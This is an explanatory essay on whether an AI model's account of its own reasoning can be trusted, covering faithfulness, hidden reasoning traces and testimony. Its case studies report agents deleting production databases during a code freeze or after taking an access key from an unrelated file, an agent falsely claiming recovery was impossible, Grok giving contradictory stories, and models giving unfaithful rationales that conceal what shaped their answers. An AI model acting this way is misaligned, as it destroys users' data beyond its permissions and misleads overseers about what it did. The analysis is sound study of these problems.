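# Trusting an AI model's explanation of itself when it cannot be checked

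## What a model's explanation of itself is

A self-explanation is text in which an AI model gives a reason for something it did, such as giving an answer, recommending a treatment or deleting a file. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write self-explanations when asked, and often unprompted. These usually read well, but it is harder to tell whether they are true, and many readers have no way to check.

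These chatbots run on large language models. A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, repeating this several hundred times for a three-paragraph answer. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, determine the output. Activations are numbers rather than reasons, and they do not appear in the chat window.

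When the user then types "why?", the model generates its explanation token by token, just as it generated the answer. Its input now holds the question, the answer and the request for a reason, but the system keeps no log of reasons to look up. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the explanation as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given, with no guarantee that it draws on whatever produced that answer. The model could construct a likely story from the answer alone. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. The mechanics alone don't establish this, because information about the real cause may survive in the activations, and the second computation may or may not use it. They do establish that a self-explanation is another output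 of the model, with no built-in authority about the others.

### Explanations, traces and summaries

Users see three kinds of text called explanations. One is the post-hoc explanation, which the model writes when a user asks "why?" about an answer. The model has already given the answer by then, so the explanation cannot have influenced it.

Most current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they restate the problem, try approaches and drop some. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and companies tend to call it thinking. Every token of the trace becomes input for what follows, so it can change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) put an affordable-housing experiment to language models and found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices under study. A trace is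 therefore a possible cause of the answer, but it need not be a complete account of the causes, since the model also computes a great deal that it never writes down.

Most people never see the trace, though, only a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version that the company supplies instead. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, the displayed text is never the raw trace. A different model condenses it, and with recent Claude models developers must request even the summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and returns a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with summaries that are off by default and sometimes empty. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists what seven companies' chat products showed users in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries, while DeepSeek,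 Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace.

In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary of the model's reasoning trace is a paragraph long and includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single plain sentence naming Paris. The model may have dropped the idea in the trace, or the summary may have overstated its importance. A reader who has only the summary can't tell which. A summary can misrepresent the trace, which can itself misrepresent the model's computation.

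A model's explanation also depends on whether the model still has access to its reasoning trace when the user asks "why?". By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, whereas GPT-5.6 models do. Anthropic's Claude Opus models began keeping earlier reasoning with version 4.5. An older model must therefore explain its last answer without seeing the trace. Even when a model keeps the trace, its explanation may not match it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports experiments that planted sentences in traces, in one case an instruction to avoid Einstein when the user had asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The planted text shaped the answers, and a model could then give the user an explanation that concealed this.

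### Why the answer is right, and why the model gave it

Someone who asks a model "Why did you say that?" may want a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the answer correct, or a causal account of how the model came to give it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition under which a justification "explains why a decision is a good one", and may or may not do so by explaining how the decision was made.

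A model's explanation of its answer can be very different from what produced the answer, as a medical example shows. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assesses two patients for heart disease and gives them different answers, though their records differ only in age. Suppose both are men with chest pain on exertion, one aged 67 and the other 42, and the model diagnoses heart disease only in the older man. When asked why it diagnosed him, it writes that chest pain on exertion is a classic sign of heart disease.

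The explanation is medically reasonable, but it doesn't account for the model's decision, because the model gave the opposite answer for the 42-year-old, who has the same pain. The difference in age changed the answer. The pain may well have contributed too (the model might have cleared a 67-year-old without it), so the explanation isn't entirely false. But a doctor who took it at face value would wrongly expect the model to diagnose heart disease in the 42-year-old as well.

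*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why?" want a justification rather than a causal account, meaning reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense. On this view it is no defect that a model cannot report its activations, since people cannot report what their neurons did either. This seems right for someone reading a proof, because whether the proof is valid does not depend on how the model found it. It seems wrong for the doctor, who will see other patients and needs to know what the model responds to. It is even worse for a loan applicant who suspects that the refusal was based on a surname. The applicant may accept that the stated grounds would justify a refusal and still want to know whether they caused this one.

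The two questions also call for different evidence. Wang (2026) makes this point in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* about models that explain human decisions, and it also applies to models that explain their own. If competent readers find a rationale good, that is enough to show that the system can write good rationales. Showing that the rationale explains the decision also requires ruling out the possibility that the system learned the outcome first and then wrote a rationale to fit it.

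### Faithful and plausible

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many papers conflated the two properties and urged their field to keep them separate. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to the self-explanations of language models. They warned that the demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes developers to make these explanations more plausible, which may make them less faithful.

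It is hard to observe what actually produced an answer, so Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar cases. The chest-pain explanation fails this test. Plausibility, by contrast, depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

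Any combination of the two properties can occur. Here are four things the model might write about the 67-year-old, given that his age tipped the decision:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Chest pain on exertion at 67 suggests heart disease. At 42 the same pain would not have been enough." | "The record gives his age as 67, and that settled it." |
| **Unfaithful** | "Chest pain on exertion is a classic sign of heart disease." | "His normal blood sugar points to heart disease." |

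The remark about blood sugar will probably do little harm, since any doctor would dismiss it. The blunt remark about age would irritate a cardiologist, who would not diagnose by age alone, but it is useful because it reveals a crude rule in the model that somebody ought to fix. The chest-pain explanation is the problem, because it gives the reader no reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

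Such explanations occur in current models. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, so that continuing straight would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle is familiar in ethics and many readers would accept it, but it does not describe the model's choices across the two cases.

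Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A model can report faithfully how it reached a wrong diagnosis, or support a correct diagnosis with a convincing reason that played no part in reaching it.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation of a few sentences leaves out almost everything about a computation with billions of steps, so Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. They also point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. If an explanation sounds right to a reader, that shows only that it is plausible.

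### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust here means the expectation that a model will be right, or right often enough for the purpose. A person relies on a model by acting on its output, for example by prescribing what it recommended. Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A doctor on a crowded night shift may follow a recommendation she doubts, and a doctor who trusts the model completely may still order a second test because the hospital requires it. An experimenter can observe reliance directly but has to infer trust or ask about it in a questionnaire.

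Users can trust a system too much. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right, but they also need discrimination, the ability to tell whether a particular answer is right. Herrewijnen and colleagues worry that convincing explanations of wrong answers will increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations.

Verifying something means finding out whether it is true without relying on the model's word. An explained answer has three things to verify, each with different tools. The first is the answer itself, and imaging the 67-year-old's arteries can settle whether he has heart disease. The second is the explanation as an argument, which a doctor can examine by checking whether he has the pain and whether such pain is good evidence of the disease. The third is the explanation as a report of the model's process, and checking it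 requires studying the model rather than the patient. One might change the age in the record and run the model again, or look for the influence of age in the model's activations.

An explanation that passes one of these checks may still fail the others. A doctor who confirms the pain and consults a textbook can establish that the argument is sound without learning what role age played in the model's answer. Sometimes passing one check settles another, as in mathematics, where a valid proof establishes the theorem. Nobody can yet check whether a forecast for 2031 is right, but a reader can test parts of the argument for it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers evaluate self-explanations as arguments and not treat them as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. This is good advice for a cardiologist, but it is less useful to the patient, who cannot evaluate the argument.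 It does not help the loan applicant, because the dispute is about the model's process.

### How far an explanation should move a reader

A reader who can carry out none of these checks still has the explanation, and it may count as evidence. How much it counts depends on a comparison. Take some claim, say that the diagnosis is right. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

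likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

To update on an explanation, a reader multiplies their earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio. Suppose a model produces a convincing explanation for 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The ratio is 70 ÷ 50, or 1.4. A reader who starts at even odds, 1 to 1, should move to 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or about 58%. The explanation is evidence only to the extent that the model's explanations differ between right and wrong answers. If the model is equally convincing in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%, however good the explanation sounds.

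A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a particular claim, so one explanation can be strong evidence for one claim and worthless for another. Jacovi and Goldberg invented an extreme case in which a system explains its answers by highlighting the input words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users who notice the pattern, or merely find the highlighted words more convincing, will do better at spotting wrong answers. The highlighting is very strong evidence that the answer is right, but its likelihood ratio is 1 for the claim that the highlighted words drove the answer, because the system picked them at random.

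## When nobody but the model can say why it acted

Several things can leave a reader with only the model's explanation of why it acted. The reader can resolve some of them by checking a manual for a few minutes, but others become permanent once the event is over.

The reader may lack the skill to check an explanation. The patient in the heart-disease example can't judge whether chest pain on exertion is good evidence, but a cardiologist can, so a second opinion solves the problem. A doctor on a crowded ward has the skill but may lack the time. A quicker check would help her, as would a rule that reserves slow checks for irreversible decisions.

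Lack of access is harder to fix because the fix depends on other people. The bank that refused the loan can rerun the model with a different surname on the application, but the applicant can't. Disclosure by the bank, an outside audit or a court order would remove the obstacle.

Sometimes no record exists of why a model acted. A log can show when a model sent a delete command, but it includes a reason only if the model wrote one beforehand, and that may not be the real reason. The only remedy is to save the full input, the reasoning trace and the exact model version before anything goes wrong. An investigator can then rerun the case with one detail changed and see whether the model acts differently, which gives evidence about the reason but not a record of it.

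When obstacles like these block every check on the model's account, a reader has no alternative to it. Whether a check is possible depends on who is reading, when, and which statement is in question. Even a single reply can contain some statements that anyone could test alongside others that are impossible to test.

The problem is worst with agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or spending money. In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) observes that a dispute over a transaction begins with who authorized it, within what limits, and what happened. A business that works on paper can produce signed forms, but many businesses that use agents have only a chat log and the agent's own summary. Neely cites requirements from the company ValiDATA AI that include a clear record of the request, the action and its basis. Ordinary software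 can log the request and the action, but the basis is harder to record because an entry written by the agent is only another self-explanation.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs that users describe in a chat. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all code changes. It then told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reprinted in *Replit AI Goes Rogue*.

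A customer could test the agent's claim about rollback by trying the feature or looking it up, even though it had seemed that only the agent could know whether the claim was true. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that reverts the whole development environment, including database changes. Lemkin did not know this at the time. But a false claim that recovery is impossible also discourages the test that would expose it, because anyone who believes the claim has no reason to try. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have rebuilt by hand a database that he could have restored.

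When Lemkin pressed the agent about why events had unfolded as they did, it also offered a motive, writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Nobody could test this as Lemkin had tested the rollback. A log can show that the agent ran the command during the freeze, but it would look the same whether the agent had misread the freeze, treated the command as harmless, or "panicked", whatever that might mean for a language model. When asked to score its bad behavior, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. Nobody had defined the scale, so the score wasn't a factual claim that could be true or false.

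The false rollback claim shows that the agent could be confidently wrong about its own situation, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. The panic story could still be true, because an agent could be mistaken about Replit's features and still be right about itself. Separate experiments have tested whether models have the information to be right about themselves.

Press reports often dropped the distinction between what the agent wrote and what had happened. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) stated the agent's claimed motive, panic, as fact in the headline, though the article attributed the word to screenshots that Lemkin had posted. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, kept the agent's apology in quotation marks. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform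 Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, and a few paragraphs later quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, on the company's backups.

Some reports attributed a motive to the agent. LatestLY ran a headline accusing it of lying about the rollback, and SFist relayed Lemkin's view that it had fabricated reports and user data as a cover-up. Anyone with access to the database could check whether it contained invented users, but that wouldn't show that they were meant as a cover-up. Calling the rollback claim a lie also takes more evidence than showing it was false, because an agent lies only if it has the right information and contradicts it. A model that simply produced likely-sounding text about the feature would have made the same false claim.

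### Grok and its three stories

On Monday, August 11, 2025, X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot that publicly answers users' questions on the platform. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. The account returned within minutes, and users asked Grok what had happened.

AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reported that Grok told some users X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. NDTV found one reply that attributed the suspension to a breach of X's conduct rules, and another that began "I'm back and was never suspended" and called the screenshot of the suspension a fake. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* counted at least three contradictory answers. The Gaza and conduct-rules explanations could both be true if someone at X had decided that the Gaza post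 broke the rules, but the denial contradicts both and fits poorly with Grok's saying it was "back".

The denial was also easy to test, because users had seen X's standard suspension notice on the account and saved pictures of it. They couldn't check the reason for the suspension, which concerned a decision at X rather than anything Grok had done. Even a model with perfect insight into its own computation couldn't find X's reasons there. X's staff could read any record of the decision, but the model could do so only if someone had put it into the model's input.

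Amin (2025), in *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X*, reports that Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason. Musk's account deserves more weight than anything Grok wrote, because he could ask the people responsible. But he also had an interest in making the affair sound trivial, and his remark doesn't identify the error. AFP found no official explanation, while Gizmodo wrote that X had vaguely cited "inappropriate posts", so the news reports differ on whether X gave a reason.

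Grok's users could check its explanations without any access to the model by comparing its answers. Anyone who saw both the denial and the Gaza story knew that at least one was false, because the two were incompatible. Someone who asked only once would have had no such warning. Ars Technica's article *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), reposted by the site Creative Collaboration, attributes part of the variation to randomness in how models generate text. The same prompt can produce a different answer about the model's own abilities each time. Comparing answers can expose errors, but it can't confirm that an explanation is true. If Grok had given every user the Gaza story, the story might have been true, or it might only have been the most likely text for the model to generate.

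Because the contradictions were public, most reporters covered Grok's explanations as part of the story and didn't present them as the real reason for its suspension. AFP called them conflicting in its first sentence. But the headline's phrase "suspension after Gaza claims" still gives a hurried reader something close to one of Grok's own explanations.

### The PocketOS confession

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using an AI agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage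 volume that held the live database. Crane wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened the previous afternoon and described April 23 as the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives April 24. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gave the date as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

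Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply opened with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently a line from the agent's instructions, and went on to say that guessing was exactly what it had done. It then listed its failures in the first person and declared that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a confession and presented it as "the agent on the record, in writing". Taken one at a time, its statements differ a great deal in how far anyone could test them:

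| Statement in the reply | What could test it |
|---|---|
| The user never asked for a deletion. | The chat log |
| The agent did not read Railway's documentation first. | A log of the files and pages the agent opened |
| Its rules forbade destructive git commands unless the user requested them. | The text of the rules |
| It violated every principle it was given. | The full list of rules, compared with the log |
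| It deleted the volume to fix the credential mismatch. | The order of events in the log, which can fit this purpose but not prove it |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. | No log; perhaps a rerun with the details changed |
| It did not understand what it was doing. | Nothing available |

Crane did check one of these. He wrote that the rules in the reply were consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with his own project's rules. But he drew more from the reply than it supports. It quotes only two rules, and the four items at the end describe what went wrong, yet he took it as a list of the agent's safety rules and an admission that it had broken each one. One of the two rules concerns git, a program that keeps track of versions of code, but the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's interface. In its reply, the agent applied the rule to the deletion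 by calling it far worse than the git commands the rule mentions. That is a sensible interpretation of the rule's purpose, but it goes beyond the rule's wording.

The reply, as Crane published it, also omits that the agent took the access key from an unrelated file, which many people would consider the most alarming thing the agent did. A long list of admitted faults sounds complete, and readers who had only the confession would not have known to ask about the key.

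A log could confirm only what the model says about the rules, the conversation and its own commands. The model could read all of these in its input and describe them accurately without knowing why it sent the command, so that accuracy lends little support to its claims about motive. "I guessed" implies that the agent considered whether the deletion would reach the live system and settled on an answer. It may instead have misread which volume it was deleting, or that question may have played no part in its computation. The log would contain the same command in each case. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* shows how easily a motive can be fitted to an act. After the fact, an observer can plausibly write that an agent overstepped its authority because finishing the task mattered more to it than the boundary, or that it stopped because it understood the boundary and chose to respect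 it.

Railway could check its own systems, which Crane could not, and what it found changed the account of the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained that the access key carried the widest permissions the company offered. Railway's API deleted the volume at once, although a person who deleted one from the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane had believed that the backups were gone and that his newest usable copy was three months old, but Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway had recovered all of the data. Crane had also written that every key had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, narrower keys existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

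Abdelwahab then stated a motive too, writing that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" toward fixing something unrelated. This matches the agent's reply but adds no evidence for it. Railway's systems had received a command with a valid key, which doesn't show why the model sent it, and anyone who had read Crane's post could have written the same sentence.

Reporters split over the confession. Landes, in *'I Violated Every Principle'*, described it as "explaining exactly why it screwed up", and the headline of PC Gamer's *Here we go again* described the agent as cheerfully admitting its violations. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further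 in Confession* argued that a chatbot "can't actually confess to anything". The writer doubted that a model that had just helped to cause a disaster could assign blame for it, and added that such a forceful confession would make people suspect that the user had made the mistake. Railway's account partly supports this. The agent sent the command, but it became an emergency because the key had such broad access and there was no undo period. The agent's self-reproachful reply drew attention away from both problems.

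### How the question shapes the reply

Crane didn't publish the exact words of his question, but asking an agent why it did something disastrous assumes that it had a reason and suggests that the reason was a fault. A model can supply a reason and admit a fault whether or not either existed. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer tells ChatGPT that, in a conversation the month before, it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and that the giraffe has now been in the job for a month. ChatGPT had never given this advice, so it had no decision to explain or regret, and any apology could only be based on the writer's message.

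Real cases are harder to judge because something did go wrong, and the user often has good grounds for complaint. In O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship, So I Asked It Why*, a developer describes spending a month repeatedly telling a model that there was no later release to postpone work to. Some of the developer's questions suggested their own answers. In one, the developer asked whether certain problems were really design choices, or whether "we" were only calling them that as an excuse to put them off. When the developer later asked what the model meant by "carry-forward", a phrase it used often, it replied that it had been "inventing a phantom future release to defer work into". That may be a fair description of the model's output, since the developer had found more than a dozen instances of it, but it also closely repeats the developer's own complaint. Although the last question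 was fairly neutral, the earlier ones were still in the model's input and may have influenced its answer.

A user's anger can have the same effect. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus when he asked it to renumber some pages. He recovered the files through Dropbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude's reply began by telling Baude that he was right to be angry and blamed its "own carelessness". A log of the session could confirm that Claude deleted the files, but carelessness is a claim about why it did so, and it is also what a courteous person would say to someone who was upset.

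A "yes" to a leading question such as "Did you ignore the rule?" may be true. But if the model would have been about as likely to say yes after following the rule, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the admission is almost no evidence that it broke the rule. A user who has saved the session can roughly estimate the question's influence by loading the same history twice, then asking one copy why it broke the rules and the other whether its actions were consistent with them. If the accounts differ, part of the difference comes from the wording, but some may also reflect ordinary randomness, so it's worth asking each version several times.

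### What the companies withhold

A reasoning trace from before the deletion would have had a clear advantage over the confession, because the model would have written it without knowing how the command would turn out or what Crane would ask. The trace might still have left out the real cause. But if the model had written in it that the volume belonged to staging, that would have been much better support for "I guessed" than the same claim made after the deletion.

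Crane could not have counted on seeing one, because Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, shows at most a summary. Most people who use these companies' models therefore normally lack access, not only after an accident. Only the company could remove this obstacle, however much skill or time a user has.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw traces from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the traces for signs of trouble. OpenAI argued that monitoring works best if the model isn't trained to make its trace presentable, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. In the documentation for its Claude 4 models, which appeared in 2025, Anthropic said that summaries of the traces preserve the benefits of extended thinking while preventing misuse.

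The monitoring argument has some force, because if users could read every trace, a company would feel pressure to train the model to write traces that look good, which would make them less informative to everyone, including the company. But withholding traces leaves the company as the only party able to compare a summary with its trace, even in a dispute over what its own model did. The concerns about rivals and misuse apply mainly to publishing traces in bulk. They are much weaker grounds for refusing a single trace to a customer whose database the model has deleted, or to an independent investigator acting for that customer.

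Users who need the raw trace can choose a product that shows it, such as those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. All three companies have also released models that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, so an investigator can examine the activations as well as the trace and repeat a case as often as they like. The strongest downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones. Users also have to choose such a model before an incident, because switching afterwards does not recover the trace of the model that caused it.

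## Is it reasonable to accept an explanation that cannot be checked?

A user with no trace, no useful log and no way to rerun the model still has the model's explanation, and may feel that there is nothing else to go on. An argument for accepting the explanation lies behind that feeling:

1. The user has to act, or at least form a view about why the model did what it did.
2. The user cannot check the model's explanation.
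3. The model is the best-placed witness to its own reasons.
4. Some evidence is better than none.

So the user should accept the explanation.

The conclusion is too strong even if all four premises are true. They support giving the explanation some weight, but even the best-placed witness can be unreliable. If the only witness to a burglary saw it at night from 200 meters away, the police would write down the description, but they shouldn't assume it was accurate. The premises also have problems.

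### Acting without believing

The first premise treats acting and forming a view as the same thing. An engineer whose agent has deleted a live storage volume must do something today, but she doesn't have to decide why the agent did it. Suppose the agent writes that it mistook the volume for a test copy. She could give the test and live systems separate keys, which helps if the agent is right about itself. She could also require a person to confirm every deletion, which is less convenient but helps whether the agent confused the volumes, misread an instruction or went wrong in some way nobody has thought of.

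The loan applicant, too, can act on the explanation without relying on it entirely. If the bank's model gives low income as the reason for the refusal, she can send in more payslips and ask for a human review, in case the real reason was her surname.

A person can accept an explanation provisionally, using it as a working assumption for some purpose and staying ready to drop it, without believing it is true. If the engineer provisionally accepts the story about the test copy, she first checks how the two volumes are labeled, because that takes ten minutes, and she keeps looking if the labels are clear. If she believes the story, she may relabel the volumes, write "confused volumes" in the incident report and stop looking. If the story is false, she loses ten minutes by accepting it provisionally, but believing it leaves the real fault in place.

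Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, similarly distinguishes treating a chatbot as a testifier, whose statements one simply believes, from treating it as an instrument, whose readings one interprets. For example, someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally concludes that it is about 1:55. The engineer can likewise treat the agent's explanation as a hint that something in its input made the two volumes easy to confuse, without believing that the agent confused them.

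### When some evidence is no better than none

Extra information cannot make decisions worse on average for someone who weighs evidence correctly, because that person ignores whatever is worthless, but real readers may not ignore it. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent confused the volumes, and the agent would write the same fluent account of a mix-up whether or not one had happened. The account's likelihood ratio is 1, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If the account's fluency moves her to 80%, she is overconfident and would have been better off without it.

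Users might reply that they don't believe everything a model writes. Iizuka has a simple formula for how much such filtering helps. Let *a* be the share of the model's statements that are true, and *b* the probability that the user judges a statement correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then the probability that a statement the user believes is true is:

ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

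If 60% of the statements are true and a reader judges 90% of them correctly, 93% of what the reader believes will be true. An unreliable source can therefore be useful to a reader who knows the subject. But readers who can't tell true self-explanations from false ones judge only half of them correctly, so 60% of what they believe is true, the same as if they believed every statement. Readers who prefer polished explanations to awkward ones could do worse, if the awkward ones are more often true. If they judge 40% correctly, only half of what they believe is true. Iizuka leaves open whether the way people filter one another's statements works on AI output, since a model may not show the same signs as a person when it is wrong.

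### Relying on experts

The best case for accepting such an explanation comes from the philosophy of testimony, which studies how people learn from what others tell them. People have only heard or read much of what they know about geography, medicine or law. They seem to have no ground for these beliefs beyond the speaker's word, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the "Vulnerability problem".

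In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something you cannot check. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, though he had never examined the evidence. Someone in his position may not have done the research, and may be unable to do it or even understand it. Hardwig thinks this person can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for the claim. If that were not enough for rational belief, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

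He also argues that people who insist on their own judgment usually end up with worse beliefs, and that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. This is the strongest support for the premise that some evidence is better than none. If the argument applied to models, a user would do better to accept a model's mediocre explanation of itself than to guess.

But Hardwig's layperson knows that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, and the chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient, for example, has grounds for thinking that a cardiologist studied medicine and looked at the scan. The equivalent for a self-explanation would be some process by which the model picks up information about what drove its answer. The explanation alone doesn't show that any such process took place. Hardwig's argument therefore depends on the premise that the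 model is in the best position to report what drove its answer, and can't replace that premise.

Hardwig accepts that deference has limits. A layperson cannot defer rationally without some way of finding out who the experts are. A layperson may also refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome, and may have to suspend belief when experts disagree. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the comparison between AI systems and experts altogether, arguing that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise however accurate their predictions are. That doesn't seem to be enough reason to reject self-explanations, since an eyewitness only needs to have seen what happened and doesn't need expertise.

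Some philosophers require even less than Hardwig does. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes Tyler Burge's principle that people may accept what someone presents as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman then imagines resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He may be entitled to believe the descriptions, but not after he opens his eyes and sees the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

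Whether models can observe their own workings is a factual question, and the answer may differ between models and between kinds of report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), for example, found that models learned a behavior well before they could report it faithfully. A model has no first-hand knowledge of why someone else made a decision, such as why X suspended Grok.

### What a novice can go on

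Goldman thinks Hardwig makes deference sound blinder than it has to be, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have independent reasons to trust that expert. He lists five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence, evidence of bias, and track records. Goldman was asking how a novice could choose between two rival experts, but someone judging a model's report about itself can try the same sources.

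A user always has the model's arguments, but Goldman warns that novices usually can't judge an expert's premises. He thinks they can still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. A quick, smooth reply is a weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce one without knowing more. A model explaining itself normally has no informed opponent, so the user sees a smooth explanation without seeing how it would fare against an expert's objections.

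Agreement is easy to get, since a user can put the question to a second copy of the model, but Goldman shows why it may be worthless. Let H be the claim that the explanation is true, X the event that the first copy gives it, and Y the event that the second copy does. The likelihood ratio for both together is:

[P(X if H) ÷ P(X if not H)] × [P(Y if X and H) ÷ P(Y if X and not H)]

Suppose one copy of a model gives an explanation 60% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Its giving the explanation then doubles the odds that the explanation is true. If a second copy agrees 80% of the time in either case, its agreement leaves those odds unchanged. Goldman compares such a source to a guru's follower, who believes whatever the guru believes. If the second copy agreed 80% of the time when the explanation was true but only 40% when it was false, its agreement would double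 the odds again, to four times their original value. Copies of one model share their training and may give the same plausible explanation for the same reason. A model from another company is more independent, but it has no access to the first model's computation.

Researchers test whether models' self-reports are accurate, so users may be able to find an assessment of a model's competence at explaining itself. The assessment is useful if it covers the same model and the same kind of report. A high score on a medical exam is evidence of competence in medicine, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can report why it made a diagnosis.

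Evidence of bias is also available, but it is hard to use. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows who funded a report can discount it for that bias. A model's explanations may also be biased, because its developer trained it to produce some kinds of answers rather than others. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) describes a "credibility trap" in which training a model to say anything about its inner states gives people a reason to doubt what it says. Users who know this still don't know how much to adjust for the bias in a given explanation, or in which direction.

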